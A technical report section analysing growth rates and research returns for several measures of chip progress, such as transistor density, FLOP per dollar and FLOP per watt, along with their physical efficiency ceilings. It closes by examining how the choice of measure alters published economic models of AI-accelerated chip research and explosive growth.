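The faster rate comes from switching off idle parts, and it can't last. A laptop that draws 30 watts 1% of the time and 3 watts the rest of the time averages 3.3 watts. Cutting its idle power to 0.3 watts reduces the average to 0.6 watts and makes the laptop 5.5 times as efficient in typical use, even though its computing is no more efficient. Eliminating idle power would then only double efficiency again, and any further gains would have to come from efficiency at peak output. Koomey and Naffziger make the same point about their own projections.

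AI chips are expensive and their owners keep them busy, so efficiency at peak output is the more relevant measure. Koomey and Naffziger noted that even in 2016, the efficiency of heavily used servers at companies such as Google was improving about as fast as efficiency at peak output.

### AI chips and whole data centres

Published growth rates for AI chips range from well above the revised Koomey trend to roughly equal to it, mostly because they use different number formats and starting years. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) report the fastest rate for a stated number format. They divided the peak speed of Nvidia's best data-centre GPU of each year from 2007 to 2025 by its rated power. Performance per watt at 16 bits rose 55% a year, doubling every 1.57 years, the same as Koomey's original figure. It grew faster than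 performance per dollar because the chips' launch prices rose 23% a year, while their power rose 9%.

Nvidia's chips had no 16-bit circuits before 2016, so the series uses 32-bit speeds for those years. 16-bit hardware in 2016 and tensor cores in 2017 raised performance roughly tenfold. Spread over eighteen years, this gain accounts for 13 percentage points of the 44% continuous annual growth rate. The remaining 31% corresponds to a doubling every 2.2 years.

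*To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026), a cost study of AI-generated content published in September, gives the newest trend. The energy for a trillion 16-bit FLOP fell by about 31% a year, from 14.14 joules on the P100 in 2016 to 1.28 on the A100 in 2020 and 0.44 on the B200 in 2024. Measured at the shortest number format each chip supports, it fell by 42% a year. The 16-bit decline was unusually fast almost entirely because of the first four years, when tensor cores arrived and efficiency rose 11-fold. From the A100 to the B200, efficiency rose 2.9-fold, doubling every 2.6 years.

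Nvidia's B300 of 2025, the newest chip in Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, is about 10% less efficient at 8 bits than its predecessor, the B200. Both perform 4,500 trillion operations per second at that precision, but the B300's rated power is 1,100 watts, while the B200's energy per FLOP implies about 1,000. At 4 bits, the B300 is about 40% more efficient, because it performs 14,000 trillion operations per second and the B200 performs 9,000 trillion.

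Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) covers Google's TPUs as well as GPUs. Epoch AI identifies Meta's MTIA as the most efficient chip at 16-bit precision, with up to 2.1 trillion FLOP per joule, compared with 1.4 trillion for Nvidia's H100.

A data centre also powers processors, switches and cooling. Epoch AI estimates that a server draws 1.53 watts for each watt its GPUs use, that other computing equipment adds 14% to this, and that cooling and electrical losses add a further 40% at peak operation. The total is 2.44 watts, so GPUs get about 40% of the power. A B200 that delivers 2.3 trillion 16-bit FLOP per joule on its own therefore delivers about 0.9 trillion per joule used by the data centre.

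This overhead lowers efficiency but has much less effect on how fast it grows. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* finds that 16-bit FLOP per watt of the ten leading systems, including cooling and power conversion, grew by 34% a year between 2019 and 2025 (90% interval 25% to 43%). Better cooling and power conversion contributed less than five percentage points, and nearly all the rest came from new chips. The estimate assumes that chips use a fixed share of the computing equipment's power, so it would miss any separate progress in switches or processors. This growth is slower than most of the chip trends partly because the data start in 2019, when leading systems already had tensor cores.

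| Series | Number format | Period | Doubling time | Continuous rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole computers, Koomey and colleagues | mixed | 1946–2009 | 1.57 years | 44% |
| Whole computers, Koomey's revision | mixed | after 2000 | 2.6 years | 27% |
| GPUs, Epoch AI, as cited by Ho and colleagues | 32 bits | 15 years to 2023 | 2.7 years | 26% |
| Leading AI chips, Epoch AI | 16 bits for latest chips | to 2024 | 2.1 years | 34% |
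| Nvidia's best GPUs, Del Sozzo and colleagues | 32 bits, then 16 | 2007–2025 | 1.57 years | 44% |
| Nvidia GPUs, *To Store or To Regenerate?* | 16 bits | 2016–2024 | 1.9 years | 37% |
| Nvidia GPUs, *To Store or To Regenerate?* | shortest available | 2016–2024 | 1.3 years | 54% |
| AI supercomputers with cooling, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | 16 bits | 2019–2025 | 2.4 years | 29% |

The energy efficiency of AI chips has improved at about the same pace as that of other computers since 2000, if the number format is held fixed and the jump from tensor cores is excluded. Memory bandwidth per watt has improved more slowly, rising by 19% a year in Nvidia's best GPUs, or doubling every 3.9 years.

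### How far present transistors can still improve

Ho and colleagues estimate a ceiling for CMOS, the standard technology for digital chips. They leave out leakage as negligible and add the two kinds of switching energy:

energy per FLOP = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × wires × voltage²)

They give each quantity a range.

| Quantity | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
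| Energy per switch | 3 × 10^−20 to 10^−18 joules | Thermodynamic minimum for erasing a bit, plus a margin for reliability |
| Switches, and wires charged, per 4-bit FLOP | 30 to 3,000 | A multiplier of 300 transistors with 10% active, up to tenfold overhead with all active |
| Wire capacitance | 0.2 to 2 picofarads per cm | A tenth of today's value, up to today's value |
| Length of each wire | 12.5 to 190 nanometres | Five times the spacing of transistor gates |
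| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | Laboratory and theoretical results, up to the industry roadmap |

Random draws from these ranges give a central estimate of 4.7 quadrillion 4-bit FLOP per joule. Ho and colleagues assume that the energy of a multiplication rises with the square of the number of bits, so the 16-bit limit is one sixteenth of the 4-bit limit, or 290 trillion FLOP per joule. This is 207 times the efficiency of an H100. The standard deviation is a factor of five, so there is roughly a two-thirds chance that the true 16-bit limit is between 40 and 1,000 times the H100's efficiency.

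The central estimate leaves room for FLOP per watt to rise by a factor of about 130 from the B200's level, or seven doublings. These would take until the early 2040s at 2.6 years per doubling, or until around 2037 at 1.9 years, the doubling time of the 16-bit trend since 2016.

The remaining room for improvement also depends on the number format. A B200 performs about 9 trillion 4-bit operations per joule, which puts the ceiling about 520 times higher at 4 bits, compared with 130 times at 16 bits. The gap widens because going from 16 bits to 4 makes the chip only four times as efficient, whereas the square rule implies sixteen. Either real chips can still save much more energy by using short formats, or the overhead around the multipliers will always prevent it.

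The industry's plans fall far short of the ceiling. Under the 2022 roadmap, gate spacing shrinks from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037 and voltage falls from about 0.7 to 0.6 volts. In the wire formula, those two changes make each connection only 1.7 times as efficient. Most of the 207-fold gain would have to come from transistors much smaller than those in the roadmap, much lower voltages, or designs that switch fewer transistors per operation. There is room to switch fewer transistors, because an H100 has about 148,000 for each 16-bit operation it completes per clock cycle, and a bare 16-bit multiplier needs about 4,800.

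Some of the assumptions probably make the ceiling too high. The wire lengths cover only connections inside an arithmetic unit and omit the path to memory. Fetching one bit from memory today takes as much energy as about 1,500 operations would at the 16-bit ceiling, so useful work could approach the ceiling only if moving data also took far less energy. Ho and colleagues also calibrated wire length on an H100 running at about 1 volt. At the 0.7 volts they give elsewhere for current processors, the estimated length doubles, which would lower the ceiling by up to half.

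The estimate excludes optical connections, analogue circuits, computing inside the memory, and reversible computing (which recovers the energy stored in a circuit instead of turning it into heat), so chips that use these technologies could exceed it. In 1985 the physicist Richard Feynman calculated that computers that switch with electrons could in theory become 100 billion times as efficient. According to Koomey and colleagues, efficiency had improved by a factor of only about 40,000 by 2009.

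### How a ceiling changes the returns parameter

A constant *r* implies that research can keep doubling efficiency forever, as long as effort keeps growing. With λ = 1 and the β of 0.2 that Bloom and colleagues estimate for Moore's law, *r* is 5. The B200 is seven doublings below the physical limit. At that *r*, closing the gap would take only 1.4 doublings of research effort, a 2.6-fold increase, and under the law of motion efficiency would then keep rising past the limit as effort grew.

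To include a ceiling, a modeller can multiply the growth rate in the law of motion by a term that reaches zero at the maximum, A_max. One choice is 1 − A ÷ A_max, which stays close to 1 until A nears A_max and makes the difficulty exponent β + A ÷ (A_max − A). Another is ln(A_max ÷ A), which falls by the same amount each time A doubles and makes the exponent β + 1 ÷ ln(A_max ÷ A). Dividing λ by either exponent gives an *r* that shrinks as chips improve.

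| Improvement left | *r* with a late slowdown | *r* with a steady slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 130-fold (B200 at 16 bits) | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| 10-fold | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 4-fold | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 2-fold | 0.8 | 0.6 |

In both cases *r* falls below 1 before, or soon after, efficiency reaches half the maximum. But the two cases differ by a factor of two about the present, and it is hard to tell from past growth which is right, because a steady slowdown looks much like a higher β.

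An energy ceiling also eventually limits FLOP per dollar, since even a free chip needs electricity. That limit is still far off. Ho and colleagues calculate that electricity for a $30,000 H100 costs about $3,000 over five years at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses their estimate of the energy ceiling to cap hardware at 10^23 FLOP per year per dollar, 100,000 times its starting value. That cap is generous because it combines the 4-bit ceiling with a starting value that matches an H100 at 16 bits, and because it assumes 360 million joules per dollar, equivalent to electricity at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. With the 16-bit ceiling and a price of 10 cents, the same calculation allows about a 1,000-fold gain.

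## The same research effort set against each measure

The five measures of Moore's law have grown at different rates and slowed at different times. Dividing each by the same series for research effort shows how much the choice of measure matters. The series is the baseline from Bloom and colleagues, which rises 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or 6.8% a year, doubling every 10.2 years. Growth rates in this section are continuously compounded.

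### When one measure is a power of another

Suppose that a measure *B* always equals another measure *A* raised to a fixed power *k*. If *k* is 1/2, for example, *A* has to quadruple for *B* to double. Since ln B = k × ln A,

growth rate of B = k × growth rate of A

Research productivity is growth divided by effort, so in every year it is *k* times as high for *B* as for *A*. The decline factor is the ratio of research productivity in two years, so *k* cancels out and both measures have the same decline factor.

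The difficulty exponent and the returns parameter do change. Because A = B^(1/k), the term A^(−β) in the law of motion becomes B^(−β/k):

growth rate of B = (k × α) × B^(−β/k) × S^λ

This law has the same form and the same λ, but a different constant and a difficulty exponent of β ÷ k. Since *r* is λ divided by the difficulty exponent, *r* for *B* is *k* times *r* for *A*.

As a rule of thumb, the performance of a processor's design rises with the square root of its transistor count. The transistor count doubles every two years, which gives an *r* of 5.1 and, with λ = 1, a β of about 0.2. Design performance therefore has an *r* of about 2.5 and a β of about 0.4. The decline factor is 18 for both measures. The two values of *r* are equivalent forecasts in different units: doubling research effort multiplies the transistor count by about 34 and design performance by about 5.9, which is the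 square root of 34.

The same rule complicates comparisons between fields. Bloom and colleagues attribute the rapid growth of chip research to its low β (0.2, against 3.4 for the whole economy), which means extra research still produces a lot of growth. But if chip progress were measured by the seventeenth root of the transistor count, it would grow by 2% a year and its β would be about 3.3. Nobody would measure chips that way, but the comparison depends on treating 1% more transistors as equivalent to 1% more economic productivity. A low β makes chip research a good investment only if the extra transistors are worth enough to users.

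The law of motion only partly narrows the choice of measure. Erdil and colleagues consider the law appropriate when exponentially growing inputs should eventually produce exponentially growing output, and they suggest using this condition to decide whether *A* should be a quantity, its logarithm or its exponential. The condition rules out the logarithm of the transistor count, which has grown linearly. It does not determine whether to use the count or its square root, because any positive power of an exponentially growing quantity also grows exponentially.

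Real measures of chip progress have not stayed fixed powers of one another. If *k* is the ratio of their growth rates at a given time, then

decline factor for B = decline factor for A × (first k ÷ last k)

When FLOP per watt doubled every 1.57 years, it grew 1.27 times as fast as the transistor count. Once its doubling time lengthened to 2.6 years, it grew only 0.77 times as fast. Its decline factor is therefore 18 × 1.27 ÷ 0.77, or about 30.

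### Decline factors and returns for all five measures

With steady growth, *r* is the doubling time of effort divided by the doubling time of the measure. Effort here doubles every 10.2 years, so a measure that doubles every 2.5 years has an *r* of 4.1.

The decline factors and values of *r* in the table were calculated for this report from published growth rates and are not themselves published estimates. Every row covers 1971 to 2014. The starting rates are the earliest available, except for FLOP per dollar and FLOP per watt, where they are long-run averages. The final rates come from series that include 2014 or begin close to it. Small discrepancies are due to rounding.

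| Measure | Growth at start | Growth at end | Decline factor | *r* at starting rate | *r* at final rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor count | 35% | 35% | 18 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Transistor density | 35% | 23% | 27 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| Transistors per dollar, Intel's figures | 23% | 10% | 41 | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| Transistors per dollar, TSMC's prices | 23% | 4% | about 100 | 3.4 | 0.6 |
| Transistors per dollar, flat since 28 nm | 23% | 0% | no finite value | 3.4 | 0 |
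| Chip performance, single processor | 22% | 11% | 35 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| FLOP per dollar, early rate in FLOP | 30% | 28% | 19 | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| FLOP per dollar, early rate in instructions | 43% | 28% | 28 | 6.4 | 4.1 |
| FLOP per watt | 44% | 27% | 30 | 6.5 | 3.9 |

At the starting rates, *r* lies between 3.3 and 6.5, so the measures agree to within a factor of two. At the final rates, it ranges from 0 to 5.1, so a forecast made in 2014 would have depended much more on the choice of measure than one made in the 1970s.

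Most of the decline factors are closer together because they all include the 18-fold rise in effort. For FLOP per watt, measured on a logarithmic scale, that rise accounts for 85% of the fall in research productivity, and slower growth accounts for the other 15%. Only transistors per dollar can give a factor far above 40, and its factor depends on whether the cost per transistor is falling by 10% a year, by 4% or not at all.

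The method doesn't work when the cost per transistor is flat. The law of motion implies positive growth whenever anyone is doing research, so it can't describe a series that stays flat while thousands of engineers work on it. An *r* of zero is therefore not good evidence that no amount of research will make transistors cheaper. Research is still making transistors smaller, but costlier silicon cancels the gain.

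The research series ends in 2014, so extending the table to recent AI chips requires an assumption about effort since then. If effort has kept growing by 6.8% a year, Epoch AI's latest doubling time of 1.7 years for performance per dollar gives an *r* of 6.0 (4.4 to 7.3 across its 90% interval). The doubling time of 2.8 years from the A100 to the GB200 gives 3.6. Huang's law gives 9.4, while GPU performance at a fixed 32 bits gives 4.4. Choices within one measure, such as the number format and the first chip in the comparison, can therefore change *r* as much as switching to another measure. If effort has instead grown by 10% a year since 2014, all of these values are about a third lower.

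### Output growth that would keep research productivity constant

In their published article, Bloom and colleagues consider whether a different output measure could overturn their conclusion. In most of their cases, research effort grows by 5% to 7% a year and so doubles every 10 to 15 years. They argue that research productivity would stay constant only if the alternative measure's growth rate, however high, also doubled every 10 to 15 years.

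For semiconductors, the growth rate would have to rise 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. A measure that grew by 35% a year in 1971 would have to grow by about 620% a year in 2014, doubling every 40 days. A measure that grew by 35% a year in 2014 would have to have grown by only 1.9% a year in 1971, doubling every 36 years. None of the series in the table comes close to such an increase. Bloom and colleagues assumed that the transistor count grew at a constant rate, and growth in all the other series slowed down.

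Annual growth in the speed of single processors nearly doubled in the mid-1980s, from 22% to 42%. Research effort doubled about once a decade, so research productivity by this measure may have been roughly constant for some ten years. For productivity to stay constant until 2014, however, growth would have had to pass 200% a year, but it was 11%.

The recent acceleration in AI chips also falls short of the growth in research effort. FLOP per dollar grew by 28% a year between 2006 and 2021, and performance per dollar grew by 41% a year between 2023 and 2025. The midpoints of these periods are about ten years apart. If research effort kept growing at its old rate over that time, annual growth in performance per dollar would have had to double, to about 57%, to keep pace.

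Ordinary measurement error does not change the argument much. If the transistor count had truly grown ten percentage points faster every year, its growth rate would be 45% at both ends of the period, and research productivity would still have fallen by a factor of 18. For density, whose growth slowed, the same correction would reduce the factor from 27 to 25. For research productivity to have stayed constant, the error would have to grow from decade to decade until it was many times larger than any measured growth rate.

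Bloom and colleagues point out in slides that statements of the form "we have to double research every *T* years to maintain constant growth" also don't depend on λ. They don't depend on *k* either, since the effort that keeps the transistor count growing at 35% also keeps its square root growing at 17%. But with λ = 3/4, the 18-fold rise in effort counts as an 8.7-fold rise in effective research, so the measure's growth rate would have to double every 13.6 years, instead of every 10.2, for research productivity to stay constant.

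The argument does assume that progress means percentage growth, and the OECD considers the choice of metric central to the dispute over the paper. In the law of motion, the alternative unit that Guzey and colleagues tried amounts to replacing the transistor count with its exponential, whose growth rate is the number of transistors added. Because the exponential is not a power of the count, using it can turn the fall in research productivity into a rise. The exponential also fails the condition that Erdil and colleagues set for an output measure, because exponentially growing effort would make it grow much faster than exponentially.

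### Matching the research to the measure

Holding research effort fixed isolates the effect of the output measure, but no single research series suits all five measures. Bloom and colleagues looked for cases whose output matched the research they could count. For crops, they chose yield per acre over yield per farmer, because tractors and satellite navigation raise a farmer's output without any improvement in the seeds.

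Bloom and colleagues left out cases where they could not find a matching research series. Their slides list the internal combustion engine, the speed of aircraft, the efficiency of solar panels and the price of sequencing a human genome. They also left out the price of light, which fell because of electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs, LEDs and other inventions. Their explanation, quoted by Erdil and colleagues, was that they did not know how to build a research series that covered all of that work.

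The manufacturing process largely determines transistor density, while FLOP per dollar also depends on chip design, memory, packaging and number formats. In this respect, transistor density resembles yield per acre, and FLOP per dollar is more like the price of light.

Intel's 2015 cost chart, with its 10-nanometre chips moved to their actual date, implies that transistors per dollar grew by about 14% a year between 2006 and 2019. FLOP per dollar for GPUs grew by 28% a year over nearly the same period, so cheaper transistors account for about half of that growth. The other half came from more computation per transistor and from changes in margins. Values of *r* calculated from the same research effort add up as growth rates do, so the 4.1 for FLOP per dollar is about 2.1 from cheaper transistors and 2.1 from everything else. The split is rough because Intel did not make these GPUs, and the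 foundries that did may have cut their costs more slowly. But dividing all of the growth by process research alone would attribute gains from chip design to process engineering.

The baseline research series includes some of that design work. The narrow series, which rose 8-fold (4.8% a year), excludes most of it and is the better match for density.

| Measure | Research series | Decline factor | *r* at final rate |
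|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor density | Broad (6.8% a year) | 27 | 3.4 |
| Transistor density | Narrow (4.8% a year) | 12 | 4.8 |
| FLOP per dollar | Broad (6.8% a year) | 19–28 | 4.1 |

Research appears to yield more for FLOP per dollar than for density when both are compared with the same broad series for research effort, but less when each is compared with the series that matches it better. Both gaps are small relative to the uncertainty about the growth rates, so these figures do not establish that either measure has the higher returns.

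Even the broad series omits some of the research behind FLOP per dollar, such as work on low-precision arithmetic at universities and AI companies. This matters only if the omitted research grew at a different rate from the research in the series. The series overstates the decline in research productivity if the omitted research grew more slowly, and understates it if that research grew faster, which seems more likely for AI chips since about 2012. Faster growth in effort would also mean a lower *r*. If total relevant effort grew by 10% a year, the 28% growth in FLOP per dollar would give an *r* of 2.8 instead of 4.1.

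In the farm data, estimates of research productivity can depend heavily on which research is counted. For corn, research on seed efficiency alone rose 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, and research productivity by that measure fell by a factor of 52. Adding research on crop protection, which grew more slowly, cuts the decline to a factor of 12. For cotton, the same addition turns a 3.8-fold fall in research productivity into a rise. Erdil and colleagues argue that in young fields, narrow input measures often grow faster than broad ones because they start from a lower base. For chips, however, the narrow series grew more slowly than the broad one, so the direction of the error has to be checked case by case.

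### When growth is not steady

The simple ratio of growth rates gives *r* only in steady growth, but most chip measures have slowed. A slowdown may mean that research has become permanently harder, so that β is higher than it used to be. Or β may be unchanged, and the measure may still be adjusting to an earlier change in effort or to an unusually fast start.

Under the law of motion, if effort grows steadily, every measure has a steady growth rate of *r* times the growth rate of effort. If a measure grows faster than this, the difficulty of improving it rises faster than effort does, so its growth slows toward the steady rate. With λ = 1, the gap between its actual and steady doubling times halves each time effort doubles, which takes about ten years here.

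FLOP per watt is the clearest test, since its doubling time went from 1.57 to 2.6 years. Koomey and colleagues found that the fast pace lasted until about 2000. A gradual adjustment under steadily growing research effort doesn't produce such a late break. If 2.6 years had been the steady value all along and efficiency had merely started fast in 1971, the doubling time would have been about 2.1 years by 1981 and 2.5 years by 2000.

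A pause in research, such as the plateau in R&D spending that Soft Machines found between about 2000 and 2010, might explain the slower pace that Koomey reported. If efficiency had been growing steadily before the pause, with an *r* of 6.5 and therefore a β of 0.154, the doubling time would lengthen by about 0.11 years every year once effort stopped growing, because each improvement still makes the next one harder. After ten years it would reach 2.6 years, which matches Koomey's figure without any change in β.

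The match is weaker than it looks. Koomey's 2.6 years is an average for the whole period after 2000, not the pace at its end. The average doubling time during the simulated pause is 2.1 years, so the pause accounts for about 60% of the fall in the growth rate. The law also predicts that efficiency growth would recover once spending rose again. If effort returned to growth of 6.8% a year in 2010, the predicted doubling time averages 2.2 years between 2013 and 2023. The efficiency of the most efficient supercomputers actually doubled every 2.6 years over that decade.

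Growth in FLOP per watt has not recovered, which favours a lasting increase in β. The end of Dennard scaling provides an engineering reason for such an increase. The lack of recovery also helps to rule out a single loss of effectiveness, in which each researcher achieves less than before but β stays the same, because growth would drop after such a loss and then climb back towards its old rate. An *r* near 3.9 is therefore more credible than 6.5 for FLOP per watt, although this conclusion depends on how fast effort grew after 2014, when the research series ends.

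Bloom and colleagues' formula for β, which divides the yearly decline in research productivity by the growth rate of output, partly accounts for slowing growth. For the American economy, the decline is 5.1% a year and growth is 1.5%, which gives a β of 3.4. Dividing the 4.3% growth in effort by the 1.5% would give only 2.9, because it ignores the slowdown. In a series like FLOP per watt, where growth changed abruptly, the formula averages the periods before and after the change. Efficiency doubled about 24 times between 1971 and 2014 if the slowdown came in 2000, and research productivity halved 4.9 times. With λ = 1, *r* is the ratio of these two numbers, also 4.9, which lies between the values for the two periods and describes neither well.

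Statistical estimation could in principle do better. Erdil and colleagues compare four approaches: the simple ratio, linear regression, maximum likelihood and Bayesian methods. The last two add random variation to the law of motion, and Bayesian methods also use prior assumptions to make up for scarce data. The law has three unknowns (α, β and λ), so estimating them without such assumptions takes at least four observations of the output, along with the research effort between them. Estimation takes even more observations when the law includes random variation.

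More years of data help little when output and effort rise together. Erdil and colleagues find a correlation of 0.974 between the two for the whole American economy from 1948 to 2014. As a rule of thumb, a correlation of ρ multiplies the effective number of observations for estimating β and λ separately by 1 − ρ², so the 67 years of data count as only about three.

In their results for the economy, this problem affects β more than *r*. Maximum likelihood gives a β of 5.4, compared with the 3.1 that Erdil and colleagues take from Bloom's team, but the standard error is 2.5. The estimates of *r* are much closer together, at 0.25 from maximum likelihood (if λ is positive), 0.27 from the simple ratio and 0.32 from Bloom's team. For a series near steady growth, *r* is therefore easier to estimate than β.

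Erdil and colleagues applied these methods to economy-wide productivity and to software such as the chess engine Stockfish, but not to chips. The methods would suit the transistor count poorly because its growth is fixed at 35%. Growth in density, FLOP per dollar and FLOP per watt varies more, but it would be hard to separate the effect of the end of Dennard scaling from that of the pause in research spending in a regression on any of them.

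## Which measure matters when AI does chip research

AI systems run on chips, so if AI takes over chip research, better chips will let more AI researchers work at once, and these researchers will improve the chips further. In a model of this feedback loop, the output measure should track how many AI researchers can run, so the right measure depends on whether money, power or something else limits their number. Growth rates in this section are continuous, and values of *r* assume that research effort grows by 6.8% a year, as in the baseline series, unless marked otherwise.

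### When better chips speed up chip research

In the simplest version of the loop, AI systems do all chip research, their software stays the same, and they have a fixed yearly budget for computation. Let *A* be FLOP per dollar. The budget buys computation in proportion to *A*, and each AI researcher uses a fixed amount of computation, so research effort is also proportional to *A*:

S = k × A

The constant k depends on the budget and on how much computation one researcher uses. In the law of motion, this gives

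growth rate of A = α × A^(−β) × (k × A)^λ = α × k^λ × A^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up as chips improve if λ is greater than β, which is the same as *r* being greater than 1. If *r* is exactly 1, the extra researchers just offset the extra difficulty and growth is steady. If *r* is below 1, growth slows down even though AI does all the work. Each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by

2^(λ − β) = 2^(λ × (1 − 1/r))

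The table applies this formula with λ = 1. The last column shows how long a 100-fold improvement would take if growth started at 28% a year, the rate for GPUs between 2006 and 2021.

| *r* | Growth rate multiplied at each doubling by | Years to a 100-fold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | 1.75 | 4.3 |
| 4.1 | 1.69 | 4.6 |
| 2.5 | 1.52 | 5.6 |
| 1.5 | 1.26 | 8.4 |
| 1.1 | 1.07 | 13 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 16 |
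| 0.9 | 0.93 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | about 350 |

Differences between high values of *r* matter little, because doubling the number of researchers can at most double the growth rate. Raising *r* from 4.1 to 5.1 shortens the timeline by only three months, while lowering it from 1.5 to 1.1 lengthens it by five years. With λ = 3/4, the multiplier at an *r* of 5.1 falls from 1.75 to 1.52, but the threshold is still 1.

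A high *r* matters more while humans still do part of the research. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025), a set of slides on an economic model of AI, models a field in which AI does a share *f* of the research tasks. Effective research effort then rises with AI labour raised to the power *f*, and chip progress accelerates on its own if f × r is greater than 1. The threshold is 20% of chip research tasks at an *r* of 5, about 24% at 4.1 and about 67% at 1.5. These thresholds are probably too low, because the formula assumes that extra work on the automated tasks can always make up for a shortage of work on the others.

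Delays also slow the loop. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay on how AI could speed up its own development, estimates that it takes months to bring a new technology into chip factories and many more months to produce a stock of chips. A new design from a company like Nvidia can often go into production at once, while a better lithography machine has to be built and installed first. Improvements in performance per transistor therefore reach the AI researchers sooner than improvements in density.

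A fixed delay leaves the threshold unchanged but rules out the fastest growth the equation allows. If better chips take a year to arrive, research effort depends on last year's chips, and the growth rate can be at most *r* times what it was a year earlier.

### From density to computation

Transistor density does not fit the formula directly, because doubling it does not necessarily double the computation that a budget buys. Suppose computation grows as density to the power *m*. Research effort is then k × density^m, the exponent λ − β becomes mλ − β, and progress accelerates if

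m × r(density) > 1

This is the same condition as before, since *r* for any fixed power of density is *m* times *r* for density. But *m* is hard to find. If a new process doubles density but makes each square millimetre 60% more expensive, a dollar of silicon buys 25% more transistors. If performance per transistor stays the same, *m* is ln 1.25 ÷ ln 2, or 0.32. Density has an *r* of 3.4 at its recent growth rate, so *m* times *r* is 1.1, barely above the threshold.

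The disputed price of TSMC's 2-nanometre wafers gives an even wider range. If they are 20% denser than 3-nanometre wafers that cost $20,000, a price of $22,000 implies an *m* of 0.48 and a product of 1.6. At $24,000 *m* is zero, and at $30,000 it is −1.2, so a given budget buys less computation on the denser process.

But this range applies to buyers of bare silicon. Logic dies account for less than 3% of the price of an Nvidia AI chip, so making them 60% more expensive raises the chip's price by less than 2%. If doubling density also doubles performance and the rest of the chip costs the same, *m* is about 0.97. That is optimistic, because a chip that is twice as fast usually needs more memory bandwidth, and memory is the most expensive component. For a buyer of AI chips, *m* depends much more on memory than on wafer prices.

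### The measures in published models

The most detailed model of the loop is in Davidson (2023), *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. It estimates how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. The model calculates the effective computation in the largest training run by multiplying software quality, FLOP per dollar, and dollars spent. Davidson chose FLOP per dollar because a fixed budget buys more computation when hardware improves.

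Davidson estimated that each doubling of cumulative hardware research leads to about five doublings of FLOP per dollar. Using cumulative research is equivalent to setting λ = 1 in the law of motion. If *A* equals cumulative research to the power *r*, its growth rate is r × A^(−1/r) × S, so β is 1 ÷ r. *Takeoff speeds report*, the long version of the study, gives the calculation for several periods.

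| Period | *r* | Growth of FLOP per dollar | Growth of cumulative research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2008 | 7.1 | 61% | 8.5% |
| 2008–2018 | 4.3 | 23% | 5.4% |
| Both periods together | 6.7 | 53% | 7.9% |
| GPUs only, 2006–2022 | 5.2 | 28% | 5.4% |

Davidson took 5.2 as his central estimate of *r*. He used the same 28% growth in FLOP per dollar, from Epoch AI's GPU data, that gives an *r* of 4.1 against the baseline research series. But for research, he used the narrow measure of R&D spending from Bloom and colleagues, including equipment makers, and adjusted it for inflation instead of wages. This series grows more slowly than the baseline, so the same progress implies higher returns.

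Davidson expected that once companies and governments recognized the economic potential of AI, production would limit the world's supply of computation more than willingness to pay would. He therefore reinterpreted the measure, treating dollars spent as the number of chips and FLOP per dollar as "FLOP per chip", and ignored the rise in chip prices that strong demand would cause. But the *r* still comes from prices. FLOP per chip also rises when a manufacturer makes bigger chips, which does not increase the supply of computation if factories are the bottleneck. Nvidia's B200, for example, has 2.3 times the 8-bit performance of an H100 but uses about twice as much silicon.

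Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, start from the same estimate of *r*, about 5. They assume that human thinking makes up 60% of the inputs to hardware research, which lowers *r* to 3. Better hardware also lets developers train more capable AI, so doubling FLOP per dollar may double the output of AI researchers twice, which raises *r* to about 6. They then reduce it to 4 because the easiest improvements come first. They lower it further, without giving a number, in deference to experts who believe that current chip technology is close to its limits.

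The step from 3 to 6 sets *m* at 2, because research output now rises with the square of FLOP per dollar. Combined with the 60% share, this multiplies the historical *r* by 1.2. Before the later reductions, any measure with a historical *r* above 0.83 would pass the test, including Intel's transistors per dollar, which has a historical *r* of 1.5. The note concludes that *r* is comfortably above 1 and estimates about a 65% chance that the chip-technology loop alone would sustain acceleration, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles.

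A footnote in the same work says that FLOP per dollar includes energy efficiency as well as the cost of making and running chips. That would be the right measure for a budget that covers both hardware and electricity. But Epoch AI's GPU series divides performance by purchase price alone, so the estimate of 5 excludes savings on electricity.

In the slides by Davidson and colleagues, hardware quality means calculations per chip, but the *r* of 5 comes from Bloom and colleagues' figures for Moore's law, which are based on transistor counts. By the square-root rule for processor design, an *r* of 5 for transistors becomes 2.5 for calculations. This matches Davidson's estimate only by coincidence, because his estimate comes from dividing GPU price-performance by a different research series.

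The choice of measure can decide the outcome in this model, which adds up the feedback loops in several parts of the economy. Growth becomes explosive, heading for infinity in a finite time, if

0.5 × f(general research) + f(production) + f(software) + 5 × f(chips) > 1

Each *f* is the share of tasks that AI has automated, and the coefficients of software and chips are their values of *r*. The software coefficient of 1 is a round number between the estimates of 0.825 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.3 for other software. Suppose AI has automated all software research and 5% of everything else. With the Stockfish value, the sum is 1.15 if *r* for chips is 5, but 0.975 if it is 1.5. The model then predicts an explosion if *r* for chips is above about 2, which is true of the recent values for density (3.4) and FLOP per dollar (4.1), but not of Intel's transistors per dollar. If *r*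 for software is above 1, the model predicts an explosion with any of these chip measures.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), a working paper by the same four researchers, simulates a similar case. In the simulation, full automation of software research together with 5% automation in other sectors would produce explosive growth within six years.

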